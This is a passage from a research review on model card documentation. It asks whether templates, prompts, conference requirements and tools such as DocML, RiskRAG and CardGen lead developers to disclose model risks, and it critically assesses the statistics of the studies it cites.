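The sentence can also mislead an auditor. If an auditor's software deletes every "[More Information Needed]" from mudit23's card and then searches for "risks", "biases" and "limitations", it will still find all three words in the recommendation. If it searches the raw file, it will also find "misuse" and "subpopulations" in the hidden comments containing instructions for the developer.

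An auditor has to remove the template's headings, comments and pre-filled sentences as well as its placeholders, and update the list of text to remove whenever the template changes. Without this screening, Chakraborti and colleagues would have counted far more than 2.2% of models as documenting risks.

Pre-filled text is harder to screen out than a placeholder, especially after a developer has changed a few words. The Helsinki card would pass a filter for empty fields because its risk section has a warning, a sentence about research and two references. The section doesn't describe an actual risk, but an auditor would have to read it, or have software check it for one, to notice.

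## Do prompts lead developers to write about risks they would have left out?

When answering is compulsory and someone checks, prompts probably do lead developers to write about risks they would have left out. After two conferences on language technology began requiring a limitations section, the share of papers with one rose from under 10% to about 98%. There is much less evidence on model cards themselves. In the one experiment that gave card prompts to only some developers, three of the eight with prompts wrote about ethics and none of the eight without them did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is also less evidence that prompts make people write anything specific, and almost none that they lead to new tests.

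### What would count as an answer

The cleanest test would be to give similar developers the same template, but add a question about risks for a randomly chosen half. Random assignment would spread other influences, such as an employer's rules or a personal interest in fairness, about equally across both halves. People who don't know which half wrote a card would then judge its text with the headings removed, so that an empty heading isn't counted as writing about risks.

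A prompt could have several effects. A question about bias might get the student with the hotel review classifier to mention the subject ("This model may be biased"), which takes seconds. It might get them to think a little longer and name a specific risk, such as the model misreading Indian English. Or it might lead them to spend days collecting reviews in Indian English and measuring the errors, which, unlike the other two responses, would produce information that nobody had before.

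### Labels and templates on public sites

Hugging Face shows every model's README.md under the label "Model card". To see whether this helps, Bhat and colleagues compared their 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models with 30 descriptions of models on GitHub that didn't claim to be model cards. Hardly any document in either group discussed ethics, and the GitHub descriptions were better than the Hugging Face cards on intended use. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the model card format did best overall. Companies ranked first on 11 of the 22 questions, and the GitHub model cards ranked first on eight.

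Bhat and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face's label and its promotion of model cards were ineffective. The comparison can't establish this, because developers chose which site to use. People who upload a model to Hugging Face may be less inclined to write documentation than people who publish their code on GitHub. If so, the label could have improved the documentation on Hugging Face without making it better than GitHub's. The samples also differed, since the GitHub descriptions covered only three tasks (object detection, sentiment analysis and face generation), which Bhat and colleagues picked partly because they raise ethical questions.

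Crediting the format for the better documents is just as risky, because these developers, or their employers, had chosen it. Bhat and colleagues suggest explicit requirements or personal motivation as the reason. A label is also a weak prompt, since it contains no question for the developer to answer.

Hugging Face also has a template for datasets, which does include prompts about risks. One of its five sections, "Considerations for Using the Data", has separate headings for social impact, biases and other limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 7,433 dataset cards that weren't empty in March 2023, when the site had 24,065 datasets. A section counted as filled in if software found its exact title with content below it. All five sections were filled in on 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but on only 7.9% of the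 cards for datasets with no downloads.

Both groups could use the same template, so the template can't explain the gap. Popular datasets may come from teams with more time, or people may prefer to download well-documented datasets. The 7.9% may also be too low, because it leaves out developers who described biases under a different title.

Developers can also fill in a section with very little text. In the cards for the top 100 datasets, "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2.1% of the text, while the general description made up 36.2%. In a 1,000-word card, 2.1% would be 21 words.

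### The DocML experiment

Bhat and colleagues came closest to a proper test with a tool they built, called DocML. Many developers build models in a computational notebook, a document that holds code, results and notes together. DocML adds a panel beside the notebook with four kinds of prompt:

- a list of the sections in the 2019 outline, always in view
- a short description of what belongs in a section, which appears when the cursor is over its title
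- links to good examples from published cards
- a warning about empty sections when the developer exports the card

The tool also links parts of the card to the code they describe, so that a developer can find and update them more easily.

All 16 participants had shared a model before. Bhat and colleagues told everyone about the model card proposal and gave a random half of them the tool. Each person received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. In the first task, they chose one of two models and completed its documentation. In the second, they built a new model from different features of the same data and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

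Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One of the three listed the sensitive features that the model used and discussed how deploying it could affect two particular groups. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The people without the tool mostly added material on evaluation, such as metrics and test data.

Bhat and colleagues mainly describe what people did in the experiment and don't report how likely this split is by chance, but their counts are enough to calculate it with Fisher's exact test. Suppose the same three people would have written about ethics with or without the tool. There are 560 ways to choose three people out of 16, and in 56 of them all three have the tool, which is a chance of 10%. Adding the equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.2, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With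 groups this small, a result below 0.05 would have required five people with the tool to write about ethics, and nobody without it.

According to a footnote, a technical fault kept one of the three people who wrote about ethics from using DocML until the end of the second task. If that person counts as having worked without it, the result is even weaker, with two of seven people writing about ethics with DocML and one of nine without it (p = 0.55).

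Six of the eight people in the tool group read the section descriptions, especially those on factors, fairness, and caveats, and some opened the example cards, which suggests how the prompts could have worked. But the prompts didn't make the cards more accurate. People with the tool corrected nine of the 24 contradictions they had between them, and those without it corrected ten.

Bhat and colleagues caution that a laboratory can't properly test this kind of nudge, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. This may have made the difference smaller, since even the group without the tool had been prompted. If so, the reminder had very little effect, because nobody in that group mentioned ethics. But participants also knew that researchers were recording them, and may have followed the on-screen suggestions more dutifully than someone who just wants to get a model uploaded.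 The experiment also can't separate the effects of the four kinds of prompt, so the warning about empty sections might account for all of the difference or none of it.

The participants wanted more freedom to change the titles and order of the sections. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from datasheets and also wanted a form they could adapt to their work. This is reasonable, but developers who can rename or remove any section can also remove the one on risks.

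No later trial appears to have given some developers a card with a risk question and others a card without one. *RiskRAG* (2025) tested software that drafts the risk section itself.

### Engineers who read a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Karen Boyd (2020) ran a similar experiment with datasheets, the documents that describe training data. Boyd gave 23 engineers an invented job for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise thieves and "suspicious behavior". The training data were 171 photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

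Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them might not have consented. Everyone explored the material for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked about their plans, and waited until the end to ask whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised such an issue.

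| First raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The difference between seven of 11 and four of 12 is promising but not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22). The engineers' comments are more persuasive than the totals. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One of them highlighted the answer about consent and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" The only person who never raised an issue had the datasheet but didn't open it.

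The direct question had a larger effect than the datasheet. Eight engineers had not raised an issue before Boyd asked the question, and seven of them then did. Because this compares the same people before and after a prompt, differences between the groups can't explain the change. The seven evidently knew enough to name a problem, but either hadn't thought of it or hadn't considered it part of the job.

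The engineers would not necessarily have put the problem in a model card. Boyd had planted several issues in the task, and ran the sessions in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. It is also easier to tell an interviewer about a flaw in somebody else's data than to publish one in your own model. And the engineers only read a datasheet; they weren't asked to write anything in a template.

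Boyd thinks that just asking engineers about ethical issues could help a lot, but warns that if the same question comes up at every meeting, people may get into the habit of answering "no".

### Compulsory sections in research papers

Researchers who write papers resemble developers who write model cards, in that both describe their own work and want others to use it. EMNLP and ACL, two leading conferences on language technology, began requiring papers to include a limitations section in 2022 and 2023 respectively. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025 and used a language model to label the types of limitation in each.

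| Conference | Section compulsory? | Papers with the section | Median length in words | Average number of types of limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2021 | No | under 10% | 150.5 | 1.70 |
| EMNLP 2022 | Yes | 97.8% | 138 | 2.49 |
| ACL 2022 | No | under 10% | 171.5 | 2.47 |
| ACL 2023 | Yes | 98.9% | 138 | 2.89 |

The jump in the share of papers is hard to explain without the rule. At both conferences, it came in the first year the rule applied. Researchers' attitudes may also have been changing, but that alone would hardly have led almost every author to add the same separate section within a year.

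The rise is larger than the actual increase in disclosure, because Thaeprasit and colleagues counted only separate sections. Before the rule, some authors surely admitted weaknesses in the discussion or conclusion.

When the rule took effect, the median length of these sections fell by only 12.5 words at EMNLP and 33.5 at ACL. This is encouraging, because only volunteers had written them before, and volunteers probably had more to say. The median could fall when nearly everyone else joined them, even if nobody wrote less. The drop was small, so most people who had to write a section wrote a proper paragraph.

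The number of types of limitation also rose, but the rule may not be the reason. Authors who reported limitations voluntarily at ACL in 2022 already named about as many types as authors at EMNLP did under the rule. Thaeprasit and colleagues also point out that large language models were spreading at the same time, which gave researchers new limitations to report.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, which is closer to a model card's section on risks. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the instructions were sparse but told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 statements and found that 90% of authors had made at least some attempt. Among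 theory papers the figure was 75%, even though NeurIPS had told those authors they could just write "not applicable".

These results probably don't carry over to an optional template on Hugging Face. A conference can reject a paper, and its reviewers see whether a section is missing. Even so, 30 EMNLP papers in 2022 had no separate limitations section, and the number reached zero only in 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues attribute the decline to gradually stricter reviewing. Nobody has to approve a model card before it goes public, and most risk headings on Hugging Face still had the template's placeholder below them in 2024.

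### Brief and evasive answers

When a question is compulsory, authors answer it, but often with little detail. The median NeurIPS statement was 138 words long. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some statements covered only benefits. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", which gives a rough idea of the balance.

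A close reading of 300 statements, which Ashurst and colleagues also cite, found that 24% mentioned bias, 19% privacy and 6% effects on jobs. Without statements from earlier years, nobody can tell how many authors would have raised these subjects unasked. But one direct sign that a template affected the content is that some authors closely followed the four bullet points NeurIPS suggested in its template file.

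NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One of the questions on the checklist is whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society.

EMNLP uses a similar checklist. Authors answer 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", including whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for all 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. They found that 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the question about risks. Yet every paper that year had a section on limitations.

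The same authors all included a required section in their papers, but more than half declined a question they were free to decline. The section and the question cover different subjects, and some papers may carry no risk worth discussing, but the difference is large. It suggests that a template gets fewer answers if it accepts "not applicable" without a reason.

Some authors who answered "yes" hadn't discussed risks either. They pointed to their section on limitations, which sometimes covered only technical details. This is a good reason to put risks and limitations under separate headings, since a shared heading, like the one in Hugging Face's template, lets authors write about only the easier topic.

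Jinnath and Zhao also found that 44.9% of the reasons main-track authors gave for answering "no" to a checklist question were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a crude measure of quality, because "Not applicable to our work" can be a complete and honest answer. Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. Of the 1,809 main-track checklists, 281 (15.5%) had at least one. For instance, an author might say that the paper used no datasets or software and then say that it documented them.

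An older checklist, on whether other researchers could repeat an experiment, did somewhat better. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced, although progress may then have stalled. However, the earlier figures come from people who checked papers by hand, while the later ones are the authors' own answers, so authors ticking "yes" too readily could also explain the rise.

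Authors can also disclose a limitation in a way that is hard to recognise. In 2025, Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 papers (1.4%) whose section on limitations didn't state any. Many of these authors presented the limitation as future work. For example, they wrote that it would be interesting to extend the method to other languages, without saying that they had tested only one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers chose which ethical issues to document, so a filled-in section may still omit the issue that matters most to a user.

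### Whether prompts lead to new tests

None of these studies counted how many tests people ran because of a prompt. Bhat and colleagues don't mention anyone in the DocML experiment measuring errors for different groups, which would have been difficult in 20 minutes. In Boyd's interviews, three of the 23 engineers, one with the datasheet and two without, proposed more testing to deal with biased data.

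The datasheet may have affected a different decision. All four engineers who considered replacing the photographs altogether had read it. But these were plans for an imaginary client, and some of the engineers' other plans were questionable. Two considered darkening the skin in existing photographs, although one then doubted the idea because facial features differ too.

The longest NeurIPS statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. OpenAI might well have done this work without the requirement.

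Review seems to lead to action more reliably than a prompt does. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes how reviewers at NeurIPS in 2020 could flag papers for ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. Removing a dataset changes the research itself, and the authors had not done so when they wrote their statements.

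The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment that did not involve documentation. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers build software to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge, then measured the bias in 8.2 million predictions. Biased training data caused most of the bias. A third of the improvement from better data came from engineers working harder when they had it.

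Researchers could apply the same design to model cards by giving some developers a template with a question about bias, then measuring the bias of their models as well as reading what they wrote. If biased data are the main problem, a prompt may be most useful before training, while developers can still collect different data, but most developers see a model card template only when they upload the finished model.

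## Which developers document risks, and what reasons do they have?

Developers who publish test results document risks more often than those who don't, and larger teams do so more often than smaller ones. But among models that competed on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones were less likely to have a risk section. In interviews, developers who explain missing risk sections mainly say that they lack time, training or interested readers, or that they want to advertise their models' strengths. The evidence that a good card attracts users is weak, and nobody appears to have tested the effect of the risk section separately.

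### Test results and risk sections

Chakraborti and colleagues found risk information for 2.2% of usable models on Hugging Face and evaluation results for 15.9%. They also examined which models have risk information, using the 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. With logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, they estimated how strongly each characteristic of a model or its developer is associated with having a risk section, holding the other characteristics constant. A risk section counted only if it contained more than placeholder text.

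The results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.5, or a chance of about 33%.

Models with a reported evaluation had 2.49 times the odds of having a risk section. Chakraborti and colleagues call them "149.2% more likely" to have one, but that figure is the increase in the odds. Since 7.9% of the sample had a risk section and 23% had an evaluation, an odds ratio of 2.49 implies that even among models with an evaluation, only roughly 14 in 100 had a risk section, compared with 6 in 100 among those without an evaluation. These rates are illustrative, because the regression also adjusts for other characteristics.

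The link between testing and documenting risks has several possible explanations. Testing can reveal faults that a developer then reports. A careful developer may do both without one leading to the other. Or a developer may fill in both sections because Hugging Face's template includes them. The regression can't separate these explanations. It covers only whether each section exists, so the tests a card describes may have had nothing to do with the risks it lists.

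### Accuracy on a public leaderboard

The second regression covered 789 of these models, all of which had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Hugging Face ran the first edition from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, including school science questions and mathematics problems. A high rank brought a developer a lot of attention.

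An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with 53% lower odds of a risk section. Standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and if they follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above the average beats about 84% of the others. For a model that would otherwise have a 9% chance of a risk section, the chance falls to about 4%.

Chakraborti and colleagues think that competing for rank can make developers less accountable. A developer with little free time may use it to raise a public score rather than to look for faults that nobody asked about. High scores may also convince developers that the model works well in general and needs no further testing.

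This is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only about 69 of the 789 models had a risk section, and the regression has 24 predictors. That is fewer than three models with a risk section per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. With so few cases, adding or removing a few models can change the estimates a lot.

The models also aren't independent. Suppose a research group released 20 small, low-scoring models with the same careful card. Those 20 cards would make up more than a quarter of the risk sections in the sample, and could produce a negative correlation between accuracy and disclosure even if competition had no effect. The regression adjusts for team size and for how many models a developer has uploaded, but it still treats the 20 cards as 20 separate decisions.

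### Teams, companies and prolific uploaders

The table shows how other characteristics relate to the odds of having a risk section. The odds ratios for team size, revisions and uploads compare a model one standard deviation above the average, on a logarithmic scale, with an average model.

| Characteristic | 7,092 open models | 789 leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports carbon emissions | 8.8 times the odds | 10.7 times the odds |
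| Larger team | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |
| More revisions to the model's files | Higher | 2.2 times |
| Developer has uploaded more models | Lower | 0.5 times |
| Developer is a company | No clear difference | 0.19 times |
| Medical model | 0.29 times, but above the study's significance threshold | No clear difference |
| Financial model | No clear difference | Not analysed separately |

The link with carbon reporting is the strongest, though only about 145 of the open models and 12 of the leaderboard models reported emissions. Chakraborti and colleagues take it as a sign of general ethical awareness. The link with prolific uploading is less certain among the open models, where it was significant only after the team transformed the data to fit the method better.

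Medical models may well have fewer risk sections than other models. Chakraborti and colleagues estimate that their odds of having one are 71% lower, with a p-value of 0.035, which misses the study's strict threshold of 0.01 but would meet the usual 0.05. They conclude that developers document risks about as often for medicine and finance as for other fields, which is too reassuring for medicine. There is no sign that developers of medical models take extra care.

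The result for companies on the leaderboard seems to conflict with the findings of Bhat and colleagues, who rated companies' cards best on half of their questions. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), an early version of that paper, adds that companies and voluntary adopters were more systematic about test results and uses to avoid. But Bhat and colleagues chose documents that companies had published as model cards, whereas the leaderboard includes anything a company entered.

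For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models (models that produce text, images or sound) on Hugging Face or GitHub. One developer described a difference of this kind within a single company. He tests models extensively for particular customers, who want proof that a model works for them. For the open models, he relies on standard benchmarks and tells users to check the quality themselves. If other companies work this way, readers can learn little from their public cards about how much testing the companies can do.

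Companies also differ. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found more safety-related keywords in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A software comparison of the cards' full text grouped many of them by developer. This suggests that house style matters a lot, and that knowing a developer is a company is not enough to predict what its cards contain.

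### Time and expertise

Hugging Face's template divides the work of writing a model card among three roles, but individuals uploaded 87.6% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted. About 86% of those projects never received a proposed change from anyone else. Most developers would therefore have to fill all three roles alone. This fits the finding that larger teams document risks more often.

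*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that time pressure and technical complexity contribute to incomplete documentation. Its survey covered 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only about 7% of the invited publishers took part. People too busy to write a card may also be too busy to answer a survey, so the survey could understate the effect of time pressure.

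*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of earlier research, found that staff give documentation low priority when their employer offers no clear incentive for it, and sometimes cut corners to save time. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), some employers now include documentation in practitioners' performance targets, which keeps them working on it. Some practitioners also worry that documentation will become an exercise in compliance.

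Developers need to know how to look for risks, so more time alone wouldn't be enough for those who don't. An academic developer told Tang and colleagues that people who build models "don't really know where to start" with evaluating harmful output. His team tried the model out informally, but without a systematic method they could write only a general warning that such models make things up.

Another developer had help from his organisation's ethics team, which contacted the developers, tried to provoke the model into offensive output, and helped write the section on bias and risks. He said it was the only section the developers hadn't written themselves. Among the cards that Tang and colleagues examined, some from developers with this kind of support included bias measurements and described how testers had made the model misbehave.

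The available tests also influence what developers report. The developer with the ethics team tested his model on FairFace, a standard set of photographs for measuring bias by gender, race and age, because it was easy to add to his code and let him compare his results with those of other models. He left out the risk that the model invents facts, partly because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for it. A second developer said he would document whichever property was easiest to measure, and considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" because they depend on culture. Yet Tang and colleagues point to research that has measured both across cultures. For these two developers, a simple, widely used test might encourage more reporting than another heading in the template would.

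Some developers may not think about the risk section. In the design study for *RiskRAG*, developers said they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a card and often overlook the parts on risk. They also said the examples of risks they saw during the study enlightened and inspired them, which suggests they weren't hiding anything. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest similar barriers, including lack of awareness, trouble understanding the questions, and a belief that ethics is irrelevant to the model, but they based these on reading cards and didn't interview the developers.

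### A lack of interested readers

Developers may see little point in writing about risks if nobody responds. One developer Tang and colleagues interviewed had documented ethical considerations at length but never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another said people "don't find it necessary". A third said users of his storytelling model skip the card and ask him on the chat platform Discord what the model does.

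Public questions about models are also mostly practical. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) collected 11,278 discussions from Hugging Face model pages that contained a question. They used software to sort the discussions into 31 topics, which covered how models were built, how to use them, and requests for other versions. A card that followed a standard template would have answered 42.5% of the questions they examined. To answer more of them, they recommend adding sections on usage and hardware requirements, which wouldn't add information about risks.

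These discussions probably understate how much people care about risks. Someone whose program crashes has a reason to post a question, but someone who reads that a model works badly for older men can choose another model without telling the developer that the warning was useful.

Surveys don't establish whether people who use models want information about risks. The risk section came second in Hugging Face's small survey, but that may only reflect the order of the list. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 37.5% of respondents who use models rated documentation as critical when choosing one, close to the 40.3% for the model's size. But none of the ten kinds of information they rated, which included the licence, benchmark results and number of likes, was specifically about risks or bias. They may have valued documentation for other things, such as installation instructions.

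### Marketing and liability

Some developers leave out weaknesses because they want people to use the model. One asked Tang and colleagues, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a start-up that sells small, efficient models, thought both bias and invented facts could technically be measured, but said the company was concentrating on efficiency first.

Fear of blame can make developers add text to a model card or leave it out. One developer's team pastes the same disclaimer into every card so that users know the team isn't liable for risky uses. Others hesitate to describe appropriate uses because they wonder whether doing so would make them responsible for misuse. Neither approach helps users decide what the model is safe for, though the disclaimer would count as a risk section in most audits.

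Developers may also believe that documenting risks is someone else's job. One argued that he didn't have to report bias because the training dataset was public, and guessed that other people might already be checking. This assumes that someone else will test his particular model, which is unlikely for most small projects. He can't rely on tests of the original model either. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content.

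Seventeen interviews can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. All the participants lived in the United States or the European Union. They had also volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do. The less flattering motives could be more common than the interviews suggest, because admitting to a researcher that you lacked time is easier than admitting that you hid a fault to attract users.

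### Does a good card bring in users?

Developers have a selfish reason to write careful documentation if it attracts users, and some believe it does. One respondent to Hugging Face's survey wrote of model cards, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model."

Popular models have longer cards. Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face, leaving out those that were very new, very small or had fewer than two likes. Cards for the most-downloaded 10% had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. The two groups overlap a lot, though. If you picked one card from each at random, the popular model's would be longer about 65% of the time.

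Wu and colleagues also trained software to predict from 26 features which models were popular, and card length was the most useful feature. But they didn't measure whether a card had a risk section. Popular models' cards had more sample code and more links to papers, which could account for much of their extra length. And popularity may lead to longer cards, since a developer with thousands of users has more reason to improve the card.

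An experiment by Liang and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They took 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote full cards averaging about 600 words. The team added 26 in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the week after. For comparison, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards alone.

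They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each change, using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in downloads for the comparison group from the change for the models that got new cards. If downloads rise by 5% in both groups because the whole site is growing, the estimated effect of the new cards is zero.

| | Models with new cards | Comparison models |
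|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 new cards) | Up 2.2% | Up 2.4% |
| Second batch (16 new cards) | Up 29.0% | No significant change |

The increase in the second batch was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.6% to 47.5%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the first, larger batch, the cards made no measurable difference.

The small number of models is a likelier reason for the conflicting results than the Thanksgiving holiday. Liang and colleagues suggest that the holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people download models then. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both changes, so it should have affected the second batch too. The comparison group is also meant to account for such disturbances, and its downloads rose slightly in the first batch. When a journal published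 the study as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), the abstract no longer mentioned the experiment.

Even a reliable increase in users wouldn't show that disclosing risks attracted them. The new cards fully described models that previously had little or no description, so any extra users may have come for the instructions. A developer who fears that warnings drive people away would need a comparison of two versions of the same card, one with the risk section and one without.

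## Can software draft a better risk section?

Software can draft a longer and broader risk section than most developers write, and many readers prefer the result to an ordinary card. But the drafts draw on other models' cards, past incidents or a paper about the model, so they contain no new test results. Language models are also less faithful to their sources when they write about risks than about technical details. A draft is most useful as a list of things for the developer to check, but the trials so far have studied people reading drafts rather than developers editing them.

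### How RiskRAG builds a report

*RiskRAG* describes a program that proposes risks for a particular model, which the developer then edits. The researchers designed it with 16 developers, who asked for concrete uses, clear priorities and advice on what to do. One said a summary should come first because "people have short attention spans".

The program draws on the 2,672 distinct risk sections that were on Hugging Face in July 2024 and on 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. It works in five steps:

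1. **Find similar models.** The program turns the model's description, the cards and the incident reports into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the cards and incidents closest to the description, ten of each in the version the researchers chose.
2. **Extract the risks.** GPT-4o rewrites each risk as a short phrase that starts with a verb, as in the AI Model Risk Catalog. It drops or adapts risks that don't fit the model and sorts the rest by type of harm.
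3. **Suggest uses.** A second tool, ExploreGen, has a language model list likely uses. RiskRAG keeps the four likeliest and links each risk to the uses it could affect.
4. **Add remedies.** GPT-4o extracts advice from the similar cards and links it to the risks.
5. **Rank the risks.** A risk ranks higher if it applies to more of the example uses, and higher still if it comes from a recorded incident.

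The finished report shows the example uses, a colour-coded grid of risks for each use, and the remedies. For a text generator, one entry is "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and the advice is to filter out such suggestions.

The ranking is crude. It ignores how likely or severe a harm is, so a minor nuisance that affects all four uses can outrank a grave danger in one. Many incident reports also don't name the model involved, so the program matches them to models by task. When a glitch made ChatGPT produce nonsense, for example, the program treated the incident as relevant to other text generators. A risk can therefore rank high because a different company's product failed.

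### Do the suggested risks fit the model?

The researchers tested the program on 215 popular models whose cards already listed risks, giving it only the models' descriptions. It found about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything on the cards. The test covered the program's raw suggestions, before it removes those that don't fit.

The low match rate could mean that the suggestions were wrong or that the cards were incomplete. The researchers read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks relevant. For Google's flan-t5-large, a language model, the program added the risks of invented facts, misinformation, unsupported languages and malicious use. These warnings are fair, but they would apply to almost any text generator.

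The program also listed 19 to 25 risks for each of four little-known models without a risk section, including 21 for what appears to be a classifier of campsite reviews. Three of the researchers rated the four reports, giving the range of risks 4.17 out of 5 but the remedies only 2.67, probably because few cards contain good advice to borrow. Outside experts would have been more convincing judges, but the researchers say they had trouble recruiting any.

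Some suggestions are wrong. The program listed misleading images as a risk of one model, although that model reads images and can't create them. Other suggestions are worrying because they sound so certain. One entry in the report for an anime character generator says that the model "produces illegal content" because its training data include child sexual abuse material. The researchers counted this as a relevant risk, but they don't describe anyone inspecting the data. Starting each phrase with a verb makes the list easy to read, but it also presents possible harms as things the model actually does.

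### Did readers choose different models?

In the first user study, 50 developers considered a language model for a hiring chatbot. Each wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model, based on either the risk sections of its card or a RiskRAG report. They rated that document, then read and rated the other kind of document for a different model.

| Does the document... | Original card | RiskRAG | Significant difference? |
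|---|---|---|---|
| cover a wide range of risks? | 3.40 | 4.46 | Yes |
| offer clear ways to reduce risks? | 3.08 | 4.08 | Yes |
| explain risks in an easy way? | 3.75 | 4.17 | No |
| suit the use in the task? | 4.04 | 4.27 | No |

Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG. The last row is disappointing, because fitting risks to particular uses was one of the program's main aims. The developers also rated RiskRAG as significantly more reliable, although they had no test results to check it against. Perhaps they took a longer, tidier list as a sign of more careful work.

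The second study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 people who worked in media. They chose between two models for describing news photographs, and between two for making broadcast subtitles. For each task, they first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a related incident and the risk information for both models, and could change their choice. Everyone used original cards for one task and RiskRAG reports for the other.

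With RiskRAG, developers and designers named significantly more risks when they explained their final choice, and argued the trade-offs better. Developers also proposed more remedies. The improvement among media workers wasn't significant. Three of the researchers scored these explanations, and their scores agreed closely. But a report that lists more risks and remedies gives people more to repeat, so the counts partly measure how much they read.

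The evidence that RiskRAG changed people's choices is weak. With RiskRAG, 82% of developers switched models, compared with 76% with the original cards. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. These gaps amount to about two developers and three designers, and the paper reports no significance test for them. Media workers didn't switch more often with RiskRAG. The researchers also picked pairs of models in which neither was clearly better, so a switch wasn't necessarily an improvement.

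Developers and media workers became less confident after reading either kind of risk information. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, which the researchers see as a sign of more careful thought, but the extra drop wasn't statistically significant. About 22 of 38 developers (58%) preferred RiskRAG, which could easily be chance. Some participants found ordinary text better for explaining details, and one suggested combining it with RiskRAG.

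Both studies were about reading a finished report. To test whether RiskRAG improves model cards, researchers would have to give it to developers who are about to publish a model and compare their final text with text from developers who get only a question. The DocML experiment tested prompts in a similar way.

### Software that writes the whole card

Other programs draft every section. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CardGen, which answers 31 questions based on Hugging Face's template. For each question, a language model predicts which parts of the model's paper and code description are relevant. It also writes a provisional answer from its training alone, which the program uses to search for similar passages. The language model then writes the final answer from those passages.

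For each of 50 models, two people ranked eight cards, one written by a human and seven by different language models. A card got 8 points for first place and 1 for last. On completeness, the human cards averaged 1.92, while those by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the language models, averaged 7.28. On accuracy, the human cards came first with 6.66, just ahead of Claude's 6.56.

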